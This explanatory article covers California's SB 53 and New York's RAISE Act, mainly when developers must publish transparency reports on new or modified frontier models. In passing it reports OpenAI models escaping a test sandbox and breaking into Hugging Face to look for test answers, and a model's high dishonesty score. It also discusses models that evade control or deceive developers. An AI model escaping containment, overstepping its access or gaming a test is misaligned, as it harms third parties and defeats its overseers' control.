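# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: when AI developers must publish a transparency report on a new or modified frontier model

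## What SB 53 requires and how it became law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest general-purpose AI models to publish information about those models and explain how they manage the most serious risks. When a developer makes a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, available to outsiders, it must publish a transparency report on its website by the time of release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. New York has since adopted the same wording in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1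 January 2027.

AI companies often update their models by releasing point versions, new reasoning modes and specialised variants. The Legislature did not define "substantially modified", so much of the argument about the law is over whether these incremental releases need their own safety reports, and who decides.

### From the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53

SB 53 was the second attempt by its author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. His first, SB 1047, reached Newsom in 2024 and went much further. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the earlier bill's terms. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut the whole system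 down, check before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence.

Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the committee quoted, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

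He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. On 17 June 2025 the group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. The group reasoned that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so policymakers and outside experts need access to that knowledge. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because the industry knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it.

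Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describe the reasoning in more detail. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, and lawmakers who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence: companies design their own risk practices and disclose the grounds for them, while government bodies check the claims. (Cuéllar helped write the guide, so it is partly an account of the approach by one of its architects.)

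Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report. Until July 2025, the bill had dealt with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection. On 9 July, he announced amendments that added public safety protocols, risk evaluations and incident reporting. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), he presented the changes as writing into law voluntary promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

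Legislators amended the bill again in early September, this time to address opponents' concerns. According to the committee, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The Senate agreed to the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

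Removing the audits probably weakened the bill more than any other change, at least by the working group's own reasoning, because audits were the most direct way to "verify" developers' claims. The remaining checks are weaker. They are incident reports, whistleblowers, and the risk of a lawsuit over a false statement.

### Whom and what the act covers

The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) largely determine its scope. A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (often abbreviated FLOP). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a company uses 9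 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one intending to use that much computing power. The act can therefore cover a company before its first frontier model exists. A frontier developer is a **large frontier developer** if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train a frontier model and still have only the lighter duties.

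To **deploy** a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, and neither does using the model inside the company.

**Catastrophic risk** has the longest definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

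- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded some harms that might otherwise fit the definition, including harm from lawful federal government activity and losses from falling share prices. It also excluded risks from information already available in similar form outside foundation models. That exclusion follows the working group's advice to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what search engines and earlier technologies already made possible. Bias, deepfakes and ordinary fraud, however common, also mostly fall outside the definition.

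SB 53 still applies only to the largest models and uses the same 10^26 figure as SB 1047, which is a little odd given the veto. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though the department can only recommend changes.

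### What goes into a transparency report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven things about the model:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Nothing here concerns danger, except perhaps the restrictions on use. A company could copy most of it from a product page.

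Large frontier developers must add the report's safety content. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model and the results. They must also state how far outside evaluators took part, though the act does not require them to use any, and a developer that used none may lawfully say so. Finally, they must summarise any other steps they took with the model to fulfil their frontier AI framework, the company-wide account of how they handle catastrophic risk.

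The report summarises the assessments the developer carried out under that framework, which the developer writes itself. How much there is to summarise therefore depends on how much testing the framework requires for each release, and a developer whose framework requires little can comply with a brief report.

A developer can meet the duty by including the required information in a system card or model card, so the transparency report may be titled "system card". Developers were already publishing these cards to describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noticed that the cards varied widely in detail between companies, which could make some models look safer than they were. SB 53 sets minimum contents for the cards but does not specify how much a developer must write about each item.

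Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, but SB 53 has no such clause.

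The developer may publish the report at the same time as it releases the model. It does not have to submit the report to anyone beforehand or wait for approval.

### The framework, the internal-use summaries and the incident reports

The transparency report is easy to confuse with three other documents in the act, which differ from it in subject and in readership.

| Document | Who must produce it | Subject | When | Who reads it |
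|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add the risk summaries | One model | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | All the company's frontier models | Review at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
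| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | One event | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services; from 2027 it passes anonymised totals to the Legislature and governor |

In its framework, a large developer explains, among other things, what level of capability it treats as a potential catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies at that level, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report. The developer must follow the framework. It must report incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury sooner than other incidents, by alerting the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

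An episode from July 2026 shows how much these documents can leave out. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected this environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They had apparently reasoned that the answers to their test might be there. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) gives the fullest account. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the event below the reporting threshold.

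The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read that exception as covering OpenAI's test. The wording looks narrower, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, which is not obviously the same as deceiving OpenAI. Even if the exception didn't apply, the fourth category's other conditions would have been hard to meet.

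A transparency report would not have filled the gap. At least one of the models was unreleased, and developers don't have to publish a report until they deploy a model. Any assessment of internal use would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The public learned of the break-in because the two companies chose to disclose it.

### No safety standard to pass

SB 53 does not require a model to reach any particular level of safety, and it has no counterpart to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to the committee's summary, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and developers need only explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. A large developer could report a serious risk and release the model the same day, as long as the report was accurate and the company's own framework allowed the release.

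Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers this the law's main failing. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI argues for a federal duty to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, which would give the public some recourse against a careless company. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes the opposite view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start.

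California's government now wants to go further than SB 53. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, directed officials to advise on, among other things, independent verification of transparency reports. Their recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing from training through to deployment, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. These changes need legislation, and for now the act remains as Newsom signed it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the legislation after taking office in January, as Newsroom America reported in *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

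### Who can enforce it, and against whom

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A rival or researcher who believes a company has skipped a transparency report can complain to the attorney general.

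A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether failing to publish a report for months is one violation or many.

The penalty clause also covers only "a large frontier developer". Smaller frontier developers must still publish the seven basic items, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine for them if they don't. The California Legislature preserved remedies under other laws, so the attorney general might look for another statute to use.

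The whistleblower rules, by contrast, bind every frontier developer, and employees can enforce them in court. If a member of a small developer's risk staff told the attorney general that the company had released a frontier model without a report, the company could not lawfully retaliate, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under SB 53 for the missing report.

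## Which models and which changes set off a report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and is either new or a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The report is due by the time the model is released.

The third question, whether the developer is deploying the model, is usually the easiest. Even a restricted release to a few business customers counts as deployment, but keeping the model within the company does not. The first two questions are harder, and the developer has most of the facts needed to answer them.

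### Counting the operations

The California Legislature counted later training as well as the original run, so a model can cross the compute threshold after its first release. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and releases it in March. No report is due. In September it releases an update that took another 0.3 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the update is a frontier model and needs a report. A report is probably due however little the update changed, because the March model was not a frontier model, which makes the update the company's first frontier model rather than a modified version of an "existing" one.

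Every later version's total includes the 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it stays above the threshold even if the update itself took very little training. Whether the developer must publish a report for such a version therefore depends on whether it counts as "substantially modified".

The count for a model seems to include only its own training and that of the earlier models it was built from. If the company had turned its March model into two products, each with 0.15 × 10^26 operations of extra training, each would total 0.95 × 10^26. Neither would be a frontier model, although the company used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all.

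Outsiders can rarely check this calculation because a transparency report doesn't have to state training compute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, has no figure for it. The total excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, so a new reasoning mode that lets an existing model work longer on each problem adds nothing to it, even though the mode can greatly improve the answers.

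### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Counting the computing used to train a model is harder when one company builds on another's work. Many developers start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Justin Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thought the statute seemed to require a company that fine-tunes such a model to count the original maker's computing too. He noted that the company may not know that figure, since Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the computing it used to train its Qwen models. The rule could also cover companies with no interest in advancing AI. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively, and if it fine-tuned the model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer.

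Curl also sees a problem with leaving out the computing used to train the original model. Companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which sell AI tools for programmers and lawyers, could then fine-tune open-weight models and release something close to the frontier with little oversight.

The policy analyst Neil Chilson read the bill the opposite way in *More on SB 53* (2025), written shortly before it passed. The bill defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing to train it. Chilson took this to mean only the person's own computing, so a company that fine-tunes another firm's model would have no duties. A commenter objected that the count expressly includes the original training run.

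Curl and the commenter relied on the clause that determines whether a model is a frontier model, while Chilson relied on the one that determines whether a company is a frontier developer. Only frontier developers have to publish reports. If both clauses mean what they appear to, Airbnb's fine-tuned model could be a frontier model, but Airbnb would not have to publish a report because Alibaba did nearly all the training. That reading seems to fit the wording better, but it isn't certain, because the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model for the amount of computing required. Curl's preferred fix was to count all the computing but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business.

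In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can rival the teacher with far less training. Suppose training took 3 × 10^26 operations for the teacher and 0.2 × 10^26 for the student (invented figures again). The student is a separate model rather than an altered copy of the teacher, and the statutes don't clearly count the teacher's operations toward the student's total. If they don't count, a company that released only the student would owe no transparency report for either model. It would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, and a large one would still need a frontier AI framework.

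Curl suggested that the state might also have to count the teacher model's compute. He admitted that this would blur the distinction between models, and that the compute would be as hard to trace as it is for open-weight models.

### When a third party makes the change

Chilson also asked who must report when an outsider substantially modifies a model. The original developer may not know about the change, and if the model is open-weight, the person who made it may be anonymous. He feared the bill would expose the original developer to fines for something it could not control, and he proposed one sentence to rule that out, which the Legislature did not add.

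Chilson's fear is probably overstated. A developer owes a report when it deploys a model, and if someone else downloads a model, retrains it and posts the result, the original developer has not deployed that version. But if he is right that fine-tuners are not frontier developers, nobody has to report on the altered model, however large the change, and that looks like a more serious problem than the one he feared.

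The case is harder when a customer fine-tunes a company's model on the company's servers. The company then runs the altered version and makes it available to the customer, which looks a lot like deployment. The Legislature did not address this arrangement.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

SB 53 lets large frontier developers decide when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. Each must describe in its framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require one. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report on modified models, but they don't have to write a framework, so the law gives them no test and doesn't require them to write their own.

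Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) counts a later version of a model as a substantial modification if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To check the first condition, Google compares versions that have finished a round of post-training with the last version it fully assessed, using measures such as size and general benchmark scores. For the second, it may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

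Both conditions leave a lot to Google's judgment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar point about the framework as a whole. It says the new version makes it easier to see when Google reassesses a model, but still relies on internal judgment and does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

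OpenAI and xAI have been less specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company to updating its report on a model if, for example, further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities and undermines the case that its risks are acceptable. That commitment covers only models subject to the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI also describes "lighter-touch" evaluations that it may run when it releases an updated model, partly to decide whether the report needs an update, but it gives no test for California's phrase. The framework that xAI (2025) published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, gives no test either, although xAI described it as complying with the act. Both omissions seem inconsistent with the Legislature's instruction to describe how the company makes this decision.

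It is also unclear how much weight a company's own test for substantial modification carries. Requiring developers to write one suggests that the Legislature meant to defer to them. But the duty to publish appears in a separate subdivision that does not mention the framework's test. The attorney general could therefore argue in court that an update substantially modified a model in the ordinary sense of the words, even if the developer had decided otherwise.

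State officials have limited means of settling the question earlier. Curl urged them to issue guidance on the unclear terms in California's new AI laws, and the attorney general could publish a view on this one, but the act does not require it. The rulemaking power that legislators removed from the bill concerned only which developers had to comply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so it might not have extended to this phrase anyway. (New York did give a state office the power to make rules.)

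That power was replaced by a yearly Department of Technology review, which can only produce recommendations, although Curl wrote that the department "can update" the definition of a frontier model. The review covers the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified", according to the full text of the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

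The department could still address open-weight and distilled models. It must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it, how simple the definitions are to use, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The present count makes coverage hard for outsiders to verify.

### Three tests applied to one update

Lawmakers could instead use a fixed threshold to decide when a changed model should be scrutinized again. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

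Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission wrote this rule for outside modifiers, so applying it to a company's ordinary point release of its own model would extend it beyond its original purpose. Google bases its test on what the model can do rather than on computing.

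A hypothetical update might add 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Test | Where the line falls for this model | Does the update count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's fixed amount | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Yes |
| The EU guidelines' one-third rule | About 6.7 × 10^25 operations | No, since the update adds only 20% |
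| Google's capability test | No fixed amount of computing | It depends on what the update can do and on Google's view of the risk |

The two computing tests will differ more as models grow. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the one-third rule would exempt an update of 3 × 10^26, which is three times the amount that makes a model a frontier model. SB 1047's fixed amount would cover updates that had become routine. A company that knows its own computing figures can apply either test fairly easily. A capability test is closer to what the public cares about, but someone has to test the model and decide which gains matter.

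Google's version also misses updates that increase risk without making a model more capable. An update that only made a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, for example, would fail Google's first condition and so would not count as a substantial modification.

### The case for a wide reading and for a narrow one

The best reason to read the phrase broadly is that small changes in training can bring large gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a point release from February 2026, shows how much can change between versions. Google DeepMind described it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", yet its average score relative to human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. On one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Its skill at cyberattacks also increased. Google judged that the model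 remained below all of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which the company thinks a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards, but transparency reports are meant to tell people about conclusions like this.

A wide reading also has some support in existing California law. AB 2013, a 2024 act on disclosing training data, defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Most point releases that a company advertises would qualify. The digest printed with SB 53 describes AB 2013, so the Legislature had this definition available but did not adopt it. A court could use the definition to interpret SB 53, or it could treat the omission as deliberate.

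Those who prefer a narrow reading can argue that thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive, requires outside experts, and would have to be repeated often because companies release frequent updates. Google assumes that a full assessment after every change is unnecessary. It sets its alarms to go off some way below the dangerous level, so that a model that passes leaves a margin for the versions that follow. Too many transparency reports could also hide the important ones. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes this argument about a different document, the quarterly summaries of internal risk, warning that they could become "bureaucratic sludge" when companies must file them "even when nothing has changed".

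The objection about cost is weaker than it looks, because the report only summarises the assessments that the developer's own framework required. A company that did no new testing could say it relied on earlier results. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is only nine pages long and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data, the known limitations and much else. A broad reading would therefore add some paperwork, but not necessarily more testing or a later release. The objection about repetition is harder to answer, though a short report listing only what has changed would help.

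### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with symbolic puzzles. That was almost double the earlier Deep Think's score of about 45%, which is a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%.

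The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, as Brittney Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, and that they showed the update was safe to release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later with its own model card.

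Those events and replies are documented, but Gallagher also inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible, and so does the new card, in which Google reported that its full safety evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro had focused on Deep Think mode. But neither fact shows which model was running on 12 February. Nor does Google's description of Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which leaves open how much had changed and when.

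If Gallagher is right, and the model was above the computing threshold, a report was probably due on 12 February and arrived a week late. If Google's first reply was accurate, whether a report was due depends on whether a better reasoning mode counts as a "modified version" of a model whose parameters stay the same. The Legislature defined an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs from inputs. That definition could include a mode, though it does not mention modes.

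In its framework at the time, as Gallagher quoted it, Google promised evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A near-doubling of the score on a well-known reasoning test seems to meet that description, and Google's second reply suggests that it ran further evaluations. But if the update was a substantial modification, SB 53 also required Google to publish a summary of those evaluations on release.

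The later results give some support to Google's judgment about the danger. In the cyberattack tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google DeepMind accounted for the extra computing, and even with a lot of computing it showed no sign of greater skill. So a large gain on a reasoning benchmark did not bring a matching gain in cyberattack ability. Users could not have known this on 12 February, because Google had not yet published the results. Neither the attorney general nor a court is known to have found a violation.

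## What Anthropic, OpenAI and others have asked for

Google decided for itself whether its Deep Think update needed a new report, but few of the public arguments about SB 53 have been about developers' power to make that decision. Developers and their critics have argued more about whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all, how far a company's own safety policy should bind it and, since the summer of 2026, whether the law should cover unreleased models.

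### Anthropic's two safety policies

In July 2025, before SB 53 reached its final form, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a transparency law. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. Developers would have to update the card whenever they substantially revised the model, a condition about as vague as the one in SB 53.

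Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the bill passed, as Gizmodo noted. It would have preferred a federal law but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. It supported the bill mainly because it thought the leading companies, which already published frameworks and system cards voluntarily, might cut back as rivals caught up unless the law required them to publish. Anthropic considered the 10^26 threshold an acceptable start but said it might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests than the bill required.

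Just before the act took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The company already had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which committed it to adopt certain safeguards or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. Gallagher argues that the framework is enforceable, unlike the RSP, but much vaguer, because it defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to specific safeguards at each level.

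Anthropic presented the split as deliberate. When it published the compliance framework, it said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but it doesn't answer Gallagher's objection.

SB 53 probably encourages this arrangement. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer for breaking its framework, but not for writing one that covers the required topics and commits it to little. Lawyers at any company would notice the difference, even if the company takes safety seriously.

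In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, said the promise had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. If the RSP had been legally binding, Anthropic would have had to keep each promise until it changed the document. It could still have made this change, since a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Similar pressure could also affect whether a company considers an update "substantial", though less strongly, because publishing a report is far less burdensome than pausing.

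### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Press accounts often say that OpenAI opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI "once fought" the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against it in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) dates the opposition to 2024, but SB 53 did not exist then, so the article must be referring to SB 1047.

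On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom about state AI rules. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it had committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto in the letter.

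Lehane argued that separate state rules would duplicate this work, and that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned that state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. In a public post the next day, OpenAI (2025) added that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

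Under the proposal, OpenAI could have met a California duty to publish transparency reports by writing documents that the public might never see. As Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out, the EU Code requires companies to write frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called the company's appeal to harmonised rules "very disingenuous", because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

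The letter is therefore more accurately described as a request for another route to compliance than as opposition to the bill, although that route would have bypassed the bill's central duty. The letter may not include every objection, since Transformer reported that the industry was making most of its complaints in Wiener's office rather than in public.

OpenAI got only a small part of what it wanted. The final act lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting, but no outside agreement replaces the transparency report. Around the time of the signing, Lehane still argued that the United States does best with clear national rules, as it had with railways and aviation.

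Lehane has since changed his position. In September 2026, he wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That fits the company's 2026 position better than its 2025 letter. He now encourages states to adopt common safeguards that Congress can later write into federal law, an approach he calls "reverse federalism".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of OpenAI's framework

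In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that combined the programming skill of GPT-5.2-Codex with the wider knowledge and reasoning of GPT-5.2. Its name suggested a point release, and OpenAI published a system card for it, so the dispute that followed was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, which SB 53 requires separately, rather than whether a report was due.

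OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a first for the company's launches. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating calls for extra safeguards. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had questioned Google about Deep Think, claimed that these should have included protections against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

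OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

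OpenAI weakened that defence by also saying that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All three are active in AI safety debates, so they are hardly neutral, but OpenAI wrote the text and could have made it clearer before the release.

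OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card instead. If this was only a clarification, SB 53 may have required nothing more, but if it was a material change, the company had to publish an amended framework and explain why it made the change. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might not protect OpenAI from liability for a failure to comply, because it covers only what a company says about its compliance.

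The system card also gave the critics much of their evidence. Gallagher contrasts its introduction, where OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards", with page 29, where it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Without a published card, outsiders would have had far less to compare with the framework. A blanket exemption for point releases would be a mistake, because it would have covered this release, the first in which OpenAI treated a model as high-risk for cyberattacks.

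xAI had made a similar argument about a specialised model before SB 53 became law. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. If a large developer did the same today, the attorney general could ask a court to decide whether the exception was really in the framework.

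It is unknown whether the attorney general will do that for GPT-5.3-Codex. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. In the ten months since, neither the attorney general nor a court has announced a finding about the release.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's request for a wider law

No transparency report was due when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, because internal testing does not count as deployment. Incident reporting rules apply even before deployment, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". In most cases, that threshold requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news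 site, that the Legislature had not intended AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents, which SB 53 did not cover either. OpenAI let the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its case. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded to the incident. Even Ziosi and colleagues, who consider SB 53 a critical first step, say California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

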